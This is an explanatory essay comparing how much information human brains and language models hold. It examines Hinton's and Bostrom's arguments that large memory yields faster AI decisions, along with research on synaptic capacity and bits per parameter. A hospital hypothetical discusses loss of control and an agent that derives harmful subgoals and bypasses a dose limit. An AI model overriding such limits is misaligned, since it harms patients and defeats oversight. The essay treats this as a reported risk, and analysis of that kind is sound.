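# Machine Memory, Human Memory and the Speed of Decisions

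## The argument that vast memory leads to faster decisions

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. The same chatbot will answer questions about medieval land law and the side effects of a heart drug, and no person has read widely enough to do that across every subject people ask about. Some researchers argue that if machines hold this much information and can retrieve it quickly, they will also come to make faster and better decisions than people. This argument has several parts, and people who accept one often reject another.

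### Hinton's comparison

The best-known statement about machine memory comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), he said the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections, while the human brain has about 100 trillion. He said the chatbot still "knows far more than you do", which suggested to him that it has a much better way of getting knowledge into its connections.

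In a brain, the connection is a synapse, a junction between two nerve cells whose strength can change with learning. A neural network is a program loosely modelled on this. Its simulated nerve cells pass numbers to one another, and the strength of each connection is a number, called a parameter, that the program can adjust. Hinton explained in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that the basic problem is how to decide whether a given connection should become stronger or weaker.

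A language model reads text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. During training, it guesses the next token, and the training program compares the guess with the actual next token and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The procedure keeps no separate file of sentences. Hinton's abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, which he gave in June 2025, describes a tiny language model from 1985 that stored no sentences but could still complete them correctly, including some it had never encountered. One therefore has to see what a network can produce to find out what it has learned, because counting its contents would not reveal this.

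Hinton's estimates of how much more chatbots know than any one person vary. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reports him saying that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human. MIT Sloan reports that he put the figure at a thousand times in the same year. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk, Hinton writes that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He does not say what he counted for chatbots or for people, so these figures are best read as impressions of how broad chatbots' knowledge is.

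The breadth of a chatbot's knowledge is hard to deny, but Hinton's inference from it is less secure. A person's 100 trillion synapses also serve sight, balance, movement and face recognition, so comparing everything a person can recite with all of those synapses makes the brain look more wasteful than it is. A chatbot was also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Its broader knowledge might come from that extra text rather than from a better learning method than the brain's.

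### How copies pool what they learn

Hinton attributes the chatbot's lead partly to computers' ability to copy a network exactly. Engineers load the same parameters into thousands of machines and give each copy different text. Each copy calculates how much to raise or lower each parameter to fit its text. The copies then exchange these proposed changes, and all apply the average.

Suppose three copies calculate changes of +0.05, +0.02 and −0.01 for one parameter. Each copy adds the average, +0.02, so the three remain identical, and each now carries the effect of text it never read. The same happens to all the other parameters at once.

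In a June 2026 podcast interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that copies with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits in this way. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, such as a fair coin flip. His figure counts the bits that pass between the machines. It doesn't measure how much they learn, since many copies will send much the same correction.

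People cannot share knowledge this way because it is stored in the wiring of each person's brain, and a list of one brain's synapse strengths would be useless to a brain with different wiring. A teacher has to speak or demonstrate, and a pupil has to learn to produce the same results, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". In the University of Bristol abstract, he says digital copies share information millions of times more efficiently than people do, and gives this as one reason why large chatbots know so much.

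This account fits training better than it fits a chatbot in daily use. Hinton has also said that copies share what they know instantly, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned. OhmyNews' Korean critique *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") replies that today's models do almost all their learning before release. Telling a chatbot something does not change its parameters. The chatbot may seem to have learned because the service stores the conversation and includes it with the next question in the model's context window, the text the model can take into account at one time.

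OhmyNews also asks what happens when one copy's data push a parameter up and another's push it down. Averaging handles this during training, but it blurs what either copy would have learned alone. The objection is stronger against the idea of machines that learn live from millions of conversations, and Hinton seems to accept part of it. He said at a fireside chat, written up by the software company Workday, that present models lack connections that change quickly while the system is in use.

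### Bostrom's list

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described many of these advantages in *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints his list of ten. Five concern hardware: the speed of the basic components, the speed of signals between them, the number of components, storage capacity, and a mixed item that includes reliability, lifespan and sensors. By Bostrom's figures, a nerve cell sends at most about 200 signals a second, while a microprocessor performs two billion steps. The other five concern software. Programmers can edit a digital mind and copy it, and the copies can have a common goal and share memories by swapping files. Designers can add special-purpose parts for fields such as engineering, where people rely on general-purpose thinking.

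Storage and speed are separate items on this list because a system can have one without the other. A warehouse of paper files holds a great deal of information but is slow to search, while a pocket calculator answers at once despite storing almost nothing.

Bostrom's discussion of storage covers two kinds of memory. He cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about one billion bits in long-term memory, less than a cheap smartphone, and infers that a machine could have both a vastly larger store and vastly faster access to it. The second kind is working memory, where people can hold four or five items at a time. He writes that a machine with more room might intuitively grasp complex relationships that people can only work through step by step.

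That "might" is the closest the storage item comes to claiming that more memory improves thinking, and it refers to what a mind holds in view. The closest counterpart in a language model is the context window, whereas Hinton is talking about the knowledge in the parameters. A model could store a vast number of facts in its parameters and still handle only a short document at a time, or the reverse.

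According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the chapter that contains the list, Bostrom thinks different kinds of superintelligence suit different tasks, but each could eventually lead to the others. This forecast of how machines may develop gives no reason to think that a machine with a vast memory already decides well.

### The five premises

Hinton and Bostrom supply most of the parts. Assembled into one argument that runs from memory to the loss of human control, they give five premises:

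1. Neural networks hold, or will hold, more recoverable information than a person.
2. They retrieve it faster than a person does, and reliably enough.
3. They can understand and weigh what they retrieve.
4. So they reach decisions of equal or better quality sooner.
5. Where decisions outrun human checking, people lose control of the outcome.

The fourth claim follows partly from the first three, but it also needs its own evidence, because things other than recall and thought can delay a decision.

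The most heated dispute is over whether language models understand. Hinton argues that a system cannot predict the next word really accurately unless it understands the sentence. For CBS News, he typed a puzzle into GPT-4. The rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wanted every room white in two years' time. Within a second, GPT-4 began to answer that he should repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. It added that yellow rooms painted white now might end up slightly off in colour as the yellow faded, which had not occurred to him. This is decent evidence that the model combined the facts it had rather than just reciting them, though one puzzle can't show how often it would do so.

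In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, the psychologist Gary Marcus goes through the broadcast transcript with a running rebuttal and says that he and Hinton disagree on many points. A more recent dissent comes from Christoph von der Malsburg, who studies computation in the brain and questions what a large memory is good for, without denying its size. *„Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen“*, Humanistischer Pressedienst's September 2026 interview with him, opens by granting that current systems process enormous amounts of data, but holds that they soon reach their limits in understanding, in abstraction and in setting their own goals. Von der Malsburg believes that machines cannot become truly autonomous without an anchor in a real and social environment.

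### A doctor and a model on the same case

Each premise can be true while the next one is false. In a hypothetical case, a sixty-year-old woman comes to an emergency department badly short of breath, two weeks after brain surgery. A doctor and a language model have the same notes, and both suspect a blood clot in the lung. The usual treatment is a blood thinner.

The model's parameters may hold more about such drugs than the doctor ever learned, but the model doesn't retrieve that information reliably. It gives the right dose when asked about this drug by name, but gives the dose of a similar drug, in the same fluent tone, when given the whole case at once. The doctor realizes they don't know the dose and looks it up.

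Suppose instead that the model immediately retrieves the correct dose and recommends the drug. The notes mention the operation, which makes bleeding in the brain a serious danger, but the model has not weighed that danger against the danger of the clot. It retrieved the dose quickly and accurately without understanding the case. Hinton told CBS News that AI was already comparable with radiologists at understanding medical images, but reading this woman's scan correctly would not settle how to treat her so soon after brain surgery.

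Even if the model can weigh the two risks in ten seconds, and as well as any specialist, the hospital still wants a forty-minute scan to confirm the clot. The doctor and the model therefore reach a decision at almost the same time, so the fourth premise fails on speed. It may also fail on quality, because the patient tells the doctor at the bedside that she fears another operation more than the clot, and nobody has put that in the notes.

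Hinton's own research provides an example of GPT speeding up one stage of the work. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese write-up of an interview from 6 October 2026, describes how he discussed a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT. Within minutes, GPT designed an experiment, ran the code and returned results, work that would once have taken a week. In Huxiu's reading, Hinton still drew on his decades of research to choose the question and interpret the result. This is a second-hand account of one man's experience, but it resembles the hospital case in that the time saved was mostly between decisions.

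In the final case, the model is both faster and better. The hospital turns it into an agent, a model that takes actions with tools over many steps, and connects it to the pump that delivers the drug. The agent adjusts the flow every few seconds, far too often for a nurse to approve each change. The staff can still keep control, although the fifth premise implies that they have lost it. Engineers can build a maximum dose into the pump that the agent cannot change, and a nurse can switch the pump to manual. People then control the range of possible outcomes without checking every decision, as long as the limits hold and someone knew beforehand where to set them.

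Hinton's fear of losing control has more to do with goals than with speed. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his view that present systems mainly try to achieve the goals people give them, and that a system may derive further goals along the way which are harmful to people. A slow agent could do that too. In the hospital, it would mean an agent that bypassed the dose limit because the limit kept it from reaching its target. In University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*, his former protégé Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, agrees that safety matters but disputes the extent and nature of the risks. Hinton answers such doubts by saying that this failure would be unlike others because, if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance", as Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces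 Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes him. Speed would add to the danger by leaving less time for anyone to notice that the agent's goal had gone wrong.

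## How much a human brain holds

Estimates of the human brain's memory range from about a billion (10^9) bits to 10^20 bits, mainly because researchers have counted different things. The highest figure is the mathematician John von Neumann's estimate of all the nerve impulses in a brain over a lifetime, as Merkle recounts in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988). It is almost certainly far too high for memory, because a brain does not keep a record of every impulse.

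This section distinguishes three quantities. The storage ceiling is the most information the brain's hardware could hold if every part worked independently. The intake bound is the most that could have entered a person's memory through the senses in a lifetime. Functional memory is what people can show they have learned and kept. The argument's first premise, that networks hold more recoverable information than a person, depends on functional memory, because information that nobody can get out of a brain is not recoverable. Nevertheless, people quote the storage ceiling most often.

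### The storage ceiling

Most neuroscientists think the brain stores memories in the strengths of its synapses. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) therefore multiply the number of synapses, about 10^14, by about 5 bits per synapse to get 5 × 10^14 bits. At 8 bits per byte, this is about 62 terabytes, which they round to 50.

The 5 bits come from a study of rats. A synapse that could only be weak or strong would hold one bit, and one with 32 distinguishable strengths would hold five, because five yes-or-no choices have 32 possible outcomes. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) investigated how many strengths a real synapse can have. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories of facts and events. They then measured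 the size of its synapses as a stand-in for strength, because the two are closely correlated.

The team then looked for pairs of synapses with the same history. An axon, the fibre that carries a nerve cell's outgoing signals, sometimes makes two synapses on the same branch of a receiving cell. Both synapses have had the same incoming signals and the same activity in the receiving cell. If experience sets their strength, they should be the same size, and any difference in size shows how imprecise the process is.

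Bartol and colleagues found 17 such pairs in three rats. The typical spread within a pair was 8.3 per cent of the pair's average size. When one axon made synapses on two different branches, the spread was 39 per cent and the sizes matched no better than those of synapses picked at random. This contrast is good evidence that the close match comes from the shared history.

The largest synapses were about 60 times the size of the smallest. The remaining step was to work out how many distinct sizes fit into that range. Bartol and colleagues required neighbouring sizes to be far enough apart for an observer to assign a synapse to the right one 69 per cent of the time, a common threshold in research on perception. With a spread of 8.3 per cent, each size then has to be about 17 per cent larger than the one before:

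number of sizes = log 60 ÷ log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

The 1.015 comes from the bell curve, where 69 per cent of cases lie within 1.015 standard deviations of the middle. Twenty-six sizes correspond to 4.7 bits, since 2^4.7 is about 26. A stricter threshold of 76 per cent gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold makes little difference.

Extrapolating from 17 pairs of synapses in one region of a rat's brain to every synapse in a human brain is a much bigger step. Bartol and colleagues don't generalize that far, and they call for measurements in other regions. Their pairs also show why multiplying 4.7 bits by the number of synapses overestimates the total. Two synapses that always have the same strength hold 4.7 bits between them, not 9.4.

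Reading the information is also slow. A synapse passes on only some of the signals that reach it, so its strength can be estimated only by averaging over many signals. The team calculated that a synapse responding to one signal in ten needs about 1,300 signals to average the noise down to 8.3 per cent, which takes 22 minutes at one signal a second. Someone who remembers a name within a second therefore cannot be reading single synapses that precisely.

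Popular accounts often put the brain's capacity at a petabyte, or a million billion bytes. Bartol and colleagues' paper gives no total for the whole brain, and its result of 4.7 bits per synapse is hard to reconcile with a petabyte. Storing that much (8 × 10^15 bits) would take about 1.7 × 10^15 synapses, 17 times as many as Zheng and Meister assume. Merkle gives the range of published synapse counts as 10^13 to 10^15, and even the highest count yields only about 0.6 petabytes.

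Zheng and Meister regard their estimate of 50 terabytes as a vast overestimate, because most combinations of synapse strengths would not produce a working brain. But counting only strengths leaves out the pattern of connections, which can also hold information because the brain grows new synapses and removes old ones. If a synapse could grow in any of eight places, its location is worth 3 bits, regardless of its strength.

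*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues, 2014) describes a computer model of this process. In the model, synapses that no memory uses disappear, and new ones appear at random until some form where they are needed to store a memory. These networks could store much more per synapse than networks that only adjusted the strengths of existing synapses. This means that 50 terabytes is not a strict ceiling, but because the result comes only from a model, it does not give a number to add to that figure.

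### Whether synapses hold the memories

The multiplication also depends on memories being in the synapses at all, and a minority of researchers doubt this. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, lists seven objections, four of which he takes from a 2023 review by Gershman:

- Two nerve cells have to fire within 40 to 60 thousandths of a second of each other to change the synapse between them, yet animals learn to connect events that are hours apart.
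- The hippocampus replaces most of its spines, the small knobs that carry synapses, every two weeks, while memories can last for decades.
- Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses come apart during metamorphosis.
- Mice that lack a certain enzyme show less strengthening of synapses in the hippocampus, but still learn to find their way through a water maze, a task that needs the hippocampus.

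Cook adds three arguments of his own, about inherited instincts, the brain's energy use and another kind of connection between cells. The argument about instincts seems weak. Mice that have never met a predator still run from the image of one, but such knowledge has to pass through the genome, so it is poor evidence about where an animal stores what it learns during its life.

Spine turnover is not decisive either. In Knoblauch and colleagues' model, the hippocampus replays recent memories until the cortex has stored them, so old memories could outlast the hippocampal synapses that first held them. The fruit fly evidence is harder to dismiss, because the flies seem to keep the memory after losing the connections.

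Nearly all the brain's proteins wear out within months, which is a related problem for the view that synapses store memories. Defenders of that view have long had an answer, a molecular switch that Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, proposed in 1984. A protein in its active state switches on newly made copies of itself, so the state survives even after the cell has replaced every original molecule. This could explain how a synapse keeps its strength for years, but not how a memory could survive the loss of the synapse.

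Cook proposes instead that nerve cells store lasting memories in the nucleus, in the clusters of molecules that copy genes. He thinks similar clusters keep a connective-tissue cell the same type for decades. He calls the idea speculation and offers no new data. For it to work, a memory must also get from the nucleus back into the nerve cell's signals within the second or so that recall takes, and he can suggest how this might happen but not demonstrate it.

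If Cook or Gershman is even partly right, multiplying the number of synapses by the bits per synapse is the wrong way to calculate the storage ceiling. The other two quantities would be unaffected, since researchers estimate them from what goes into a person and what comes out.

### What a lifetime can bring in

Zheng and Meister's upper limit on how much a person can take in starts from the person's information rate. They measure this rate by asking how many different things a person could do in a given time, counting only the differences that matter to the task. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister gives the example of a typist copying a manuscript, who could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Ten yes-or-no choices have 1,024 possible outcomes, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second.

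The paper calculates the rate from typing speed. A very good typist manages 120 words a minute, which is ten keystrokes a second at five letters a word. A letter picked at random from the alphabet would carry nearly 5 bits, but English is so predictable that each letter adds only about 1 bit on average to what a reader could already guess. Ten letters a second therefore carry about 10 bits. Typists depend on that predictability, since their speed drops sharply when they copy random letters.

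Finger speed might be the limit here, so Zheng and Meister also looked at contests that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, so he took in about 12 bits a second.

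In speed cards, the competitor memorizes the order of a shuffled pack and has to reproduce it five minutes after first seeing it. A pack has about 2^226 possible orders. The 2018 record holder memorized one in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 18 bits a second. The record for memorizing random ones and zeros is 1,467 digits in five minutes, or only 5 bits a second.

Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second is a round number for a range that goes from about 5 for choosing between responses in a laboratory to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* puts reading at about 40 bits a second and movement at about 10, but the deliberate control of thought at only 3 to 4.

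Someone who took in 10 bits every second for a century (about 3.2 billion seconds), without sleeping or forgetting, would accumulate about 3.2 × 10^10 bits, just under 4 gigabytes (billion bytes). Zheng and Meister describe this as learning at the pace of a speed-cards champion, although the champion's 18 bits a second would give 7 gigabytes. At 50 bits a second, the total would be 20 gigabytes.

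The estimate also includes what a person might inherit. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four chemical letters and so holds 2 bits, which adds 0.8 gigabytes even if every base shaped the brain. This brings the total to about 5 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of the 50 terabytes. If the rate were wrong by a factor of five, the total would still be far smaller than 50 terabytes.

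The best-known objection is that people do a great deal without paying attention to it. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He still found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. In 2025 he and Pruszynski published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, which Cook cites.

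Sauerbrei's point weakens the claim about how fast the brain works more than the claim about how much it stores. A walker makes many small corrections to keep their balance and doesn't need to remember any of them. The walker does retain the skill of walking, but nobody has a good way to count the bits in that skill.

Unconscious perception challenges the intake bound more directly. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can send about 1.6 billion bits a second, so if even a small part of this left a permanent trace without the person noticing, the bound of 4 gigabytes would be far too low. Zheng and Meister respond with an experiment in which raising kittens among vertical stripes changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw edges with orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning this new range perfectly adds log2(180/40), or about 2 bits, of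 information. The same statistics hold across the whole field of view, so the brain doesn't have to learn them again for each spot.

That works for general features of the visual world, but it is less convincing for what people learn about particular faces, voices and places. Zheng and Meister concede that some unconscious process might get around the limit, though they know of no convincing proposal for one.

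A 1970 report on photographic memory described a single subject who could combine two random dot patterns seen on different days, which would have required taking in about 100 bits a second. No supporting study has appeared since, and people with that ability ought to be winning memory contests.

### What people can show they remember

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at the telephone research company Bell Communications Research, tried to measure human memory without guessing at the brain's hardware. He based some estimates on how fast people take information into long-term memory and lose it, and others on how much a person must know to perform as people do. The estimates were around 10^9 bits, the same order of magnitude as the figure Bostrom quotes.

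According to Merkle, the rates come from Landauer's review of experiments by himself and others in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, music and nonsense syllables. After minutes or days, they took a true-or-false or multiple-choice test, which can detect even a vague memory. Often a second group took the same test without studying the material. The difference between the groups' scores showed how much people had remembered rather than guessed, and dividing this by the time spent studying gave a rate.

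The rate was close to 2 bits a second for every kind of material. At that rate, seventy years of sixteen-hour days would give about 3 × 10^9 bits, or nearly 400 megabytes (million bytes), before any long-term forgetting. Merkle thinks the estimate is accurate only to within a factor of about ten. The estimate is several times lower than the intake bound, as expected, because the contestants were memorizing as hard as they could, while Landauer's subjects were mostly reading and looking.

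Turning a test score into bits takes an assumption about how memory works. For pictures, Landauer assumed that the brain gives each one a random code, as Mollica and Piantadosi explain in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (2019). A ten-bit code has only 1,024 possible values, so after several hundred pictures, a new one would often share a code with an old one and seem familiar. The fewer of these mistakes people make, the longer the code must be. Landauer arrived at 10 to 14 bits per picture. He also estimated how many words Stanford students knew and counted each word as 30 to 50 bits.

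Human memory seems most impressive for pictures. In an experiment that Standing published in 1973, people saw 10,000 pictures and then had to pick the old picture from pairs of one old and one new. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* reports that they were right 83 per cent of the time. Someone who remembered nothing would score 50 per cent, so 83 per cent corresponds to remembering about 6,600 of the pictures and guessing at the rest. In another study, people who had seen 2,560 slides for ten seconds each still scored above 90 per cent several days later.

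The weakness of both experiments is that the old and new pictures looked very different, so a person who remembered only "a dog on a beach" could reject a picture of a church. In 2008, Brady, Konkle, Alvarez and Oliva showed people 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over five and a half hours, and then tested them with pictures that were harder to tell apart. People clearly remembered more than the gist. They scored 92 per cent when the wrong picture was a different kind of object, 88 per cent when it was another example of the same kind, and 87 per cent when it was the same object in a different state or position.

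Mollica and Piantadosi report that, by the random-code method, Brady and colleagues' results imply room for 2^13.8 different items, or about 14 bits a picture. Ferrara, Furlong and colleagues (2017), in *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood*, ran similar tests on children aged four and six, whose scores imply a little over 10 bits a picture. Fourteen bits in three seconds is less than 5 bits a second, well within Zheng and Meister's range. At 14 bits each, recognizing 10,000 pictures takes only about 17 kilobytes (thousand bytes) of storage, less than a single photograph on a phone.

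The method can still miss things, because a test reveals only the remembered details that the wrong picture lacks. People may also remember pictures they never tried to learn. Kuhbandner, Rosas-Corona and Spachtholz (2017), in *High-Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memory within an Unattended Blink of an Eye*, showed people a rapid stream of pictures with words printed over them and told them to watch for repeated words. In a surprise test afterwards, people recognized the pictures well above chance. Each picture was on screen for half a second, with a fifth of a second before the next. Even if every picture had left the full 14 bits in memory, that would be 20 bits a second. Over a lifetime, that rate would give about twice Zheng and Meister's 4 gigabytes, still far less than 50 terabytes.

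Mollica and Piantadosi estimate how much information people learn about language. They take a child's uncertainty about a feature of English before learning it and subtract the uncertainty that remains in an adult. In grammar, for example, "Jill's sister cried" could be grouped in two ways, with "sister" belonging either to "Jill's" or to "cried", so knowing the right grouping is worth one bit. Longer sentences have many more possible groupings and so are worth more bits.

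| What an adult speaker knows | How Mollica and Piantadosi count it | Best guess in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds at 15 bits each | 750 |
| Forms of words | 40,000 words and idioms at 10 bits each | 400,000 |
| Meanings of words | 40,000 at 300 bits each | 12,000,000 |
| How common words are | 40,000 at 2 bits each | 80,000 |
| Grammar | Groupings of words in 111 textbook sentences | 697 |

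The total is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes. Word meanings make up 96 per cent of it and are the least certain part of the estimate. Mollica and Piantadosi treat a word's meaning as a small region in a space with 300 dimensions, and count about one bit for narrowing down each dimension. With 500 dimensions and two bits for each, the total rises to 40 million bits. If children already had all the concepts and only had to match words to them, the total would fall to about 1 million bits.

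Even the best guess means learning about 1,900 bits a day for 18 years, and each day's learning would take only three minutes at 10 bits a second. The total is little more than 1 per cent of Landauer's billion bits. That gap is plausible because the count covers knowledge of English, not of the world. It includes the meaning of "volcano" but no particular eruption. Mollica and Piantadosi also leave out accents, conversational habits and knowledge of which words tend to follow which.

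Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure what a person stores when learning to ride a bicycle. The information in a memorized pack of cards can be calculated from the number of possible orders, but nobody has a comparable list of ways to ride a bicycle. Landauer's estimate of a billion bits therefore covers things like facts, words, pictures and tunes. It is reasonable to compare that figure with a language model's stock of facts, but it leaves out much of what a brain learns.

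Landauer's critics also questioned what his number measured. In 1988 he answered one of them, Hunter, with a paper whose title calls it an estimate of "how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities". The distinction matters for Hinton's comparison of chatbots and brains. A billion bits spread over 10^14 synapses is one bit for every 100,000 synapses, which looks very wasteful. Landauer speculated that the spare hardware lets people retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively. Zheng and Meister suggest more modestly that the brain has so much room that it can get by with inefficient or repetitive ways of storing things. Both ideas are guesses, but if either is right, a brain could store few facts per synapse without having a poor way of learning.

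## How much a neural network holds

A neural network's storage limit is much easier to calculate than a brain's. Developers usually train language models with 16-bit parameters, so a network with a trillion such parameters cannot hold more than 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. Measuring how much of that space training fills is harder. A chatbot may answer questions about medieval land law, but nobody knows how many bits the law books contain, how much of their content a reader could guess, or how often they appeared in the training text.

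Researchers avoid this problem by training small networks from scratch on randomly generated material. Because the material is random, they know exactly how many bits there are to learn, and the network cannot infer any of them from anything else.

### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on biographies of invented people. Their program picks each person's pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random from fixed lists. There are 300 universities, so recording which one a person attended takes log2(300), or 8.2 bits. Recording all six attributes, excluding the name, takes 47.6 bits per person.

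The program then turns the facts into English. It has 50 sentence templates for each kind of fact and shuffles the order of the sentences, so the same facts appear repeatedly in different words. The network trains on this text the same way a chatbot does.

Allen-Zhu and Li measure what a network has learned by the probability it gives to the right answer. A network that had learned nothing would give the right university a probability of 1/300, which corresponds to 8.2 bits of uncertainty. If the trained network gives it 1/2, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the network has learned 7.2 bits. Only the words that state facts count, so learning that "faculty members at" often follows "guidance from" does not add to the total.

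Allen-Zhu and Li tested many networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters, mostly variants of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The best stored 2 bits per parameter at every size, whether they had many narrow layers or a few wide ones. The longer version of the paper, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), adds that none exceeded 2.3 bits, and that networks given no more than 1.8 bits per parameter to learn got nearly everything right. At that rate, a network with 100 million parameters could learn the biographies of about 3.4 million people.

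The first premise requires recoverable information, so a network must be able to do more than recite the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each network a little further on questions such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?" for half the people, then tested it on the other half. The networks answered nearly as well as they completed the original sentences. Accuracy fell noticeably, by a factor of 1.2, only in networks that were already full. Networks that had always seen a person's facts in the same sentences, rather than in varied wording, could answer almost no questions.

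The networks needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one appearance of the fact in any wording, so a single pass through Wikipedia might expose a network to the capital of the United States a thousand times. A network therefore stores obscure facts less efficiently than famous ones.

Useless text does more damage. In one experiment, only an eighth of the training text described people the network would be tested on. The rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so the same person rarely appeared twice. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the network stored about one-twentieth as much useful information as it did without the useless text. Even with 300 exposures, it stored only a third as much. Useless text that repeated facts about the same 1,000 people did no harm.

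Adding a special marker to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss in capacity from a factor of twenty to a factor of two, even though the training included no explanation of the marker. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. Ordinary web pages contain many one-off details, such as product serial numbers, so 2 bits per parameter is closer to what a network can reach in ideal conditions than to what a working chatbot holds.

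### Random tokens

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sequences of random tokens instead of language. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, because 2^11 is 2,048, so a whole sequence carries 704 bits. The sequences follow no pattern, so a network can predict them only by memorizing them.

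The team measured memorization by compression. A compression program can use a network's predictions to shorten a text, using few bits for tokens to which the network gives a high probability. If this shrinks a 704-bit sequence to 100 bits, the network has memorized 604 bits of it. The team added up the memorized bits over the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with larger datasets until the total stopped rising.

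A network with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 sequences. The networks with 16-bit parameters held an average of 3.5 bits per parameter, and the paper's headline estimate is 3.6. The version for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, *How much can language models memorize?*, also gives 3.6.

Memorization is harder to measure in ordinary text because a network can predict much of the text without having memorized it. A network that correctly completes "2^100 =" may have memorized the answer or calculated it. Morris and colleagues separate the two with a reference model, usually a larger network that has learned from much more text. Suppose the reference model can compress a sentence to 90 bits and the network under test can compress it to 30. The 60-bit difference counts as memorization. If both compress the sentence to 30 bits, none of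 it counts as memorization, because general knowledge of the language was enough.

When Morris and colleagues trained networks on more text than they could memorize, the networks kept less about individual passages. Their predictions of passages they had never seen got worse as the amount of training text approached their capacity, then improved once it exceeded capacity. One possible explanation is that a network without room to store every passage separately has to store what the passages have in common.

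The passages that networks still memorized tended to be unusual. Of the 20 that one overfull network had memorized best, 17 contained text in languages other than English, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The network could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token. Some of a network's capacity therefore goes to storing scraps of text rather than knowledge.

A network can also learn a general rule before it runs out of room to memorize, though spare capacity can delay this. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small networks on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Some networks had enough capacity to memorize every example but learned the rule straight away. Larger ones memorized the examples first and learned the rule later, a delay known as grokking. Song and Ye's explanation is that larger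 networks memorize faster, so they tend to memorize the examples before they find the rule.

### Why the two figures differ

The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits probably comes mostly from differences in what the networks had to learn and what the researchers counted. A network trained on biographies uses some of its parameters to handle English sentences and recognize names, and the researchers counted little or none of that, whereas they counted every token when the training data was random.

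Morris and colleagues also trained for longer. They ran a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so a network that could just hold 36,000 sequences was trained on each about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 times in Allen-Zhu and Li's work. But longer training doesn't seem to be the main reason the results differ. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 40,000 exposures and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 bits per parameter with its larger datasets.

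Their paper seems at first to contradict the idea that a network holds a fixed number of bits per parameter. They generated random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France" and searched for the smallest network that could learn them all. They argue that earlier researchers did not tune their training carefully enough, and that the number of facts a network can hold grows faster than its parameter count.

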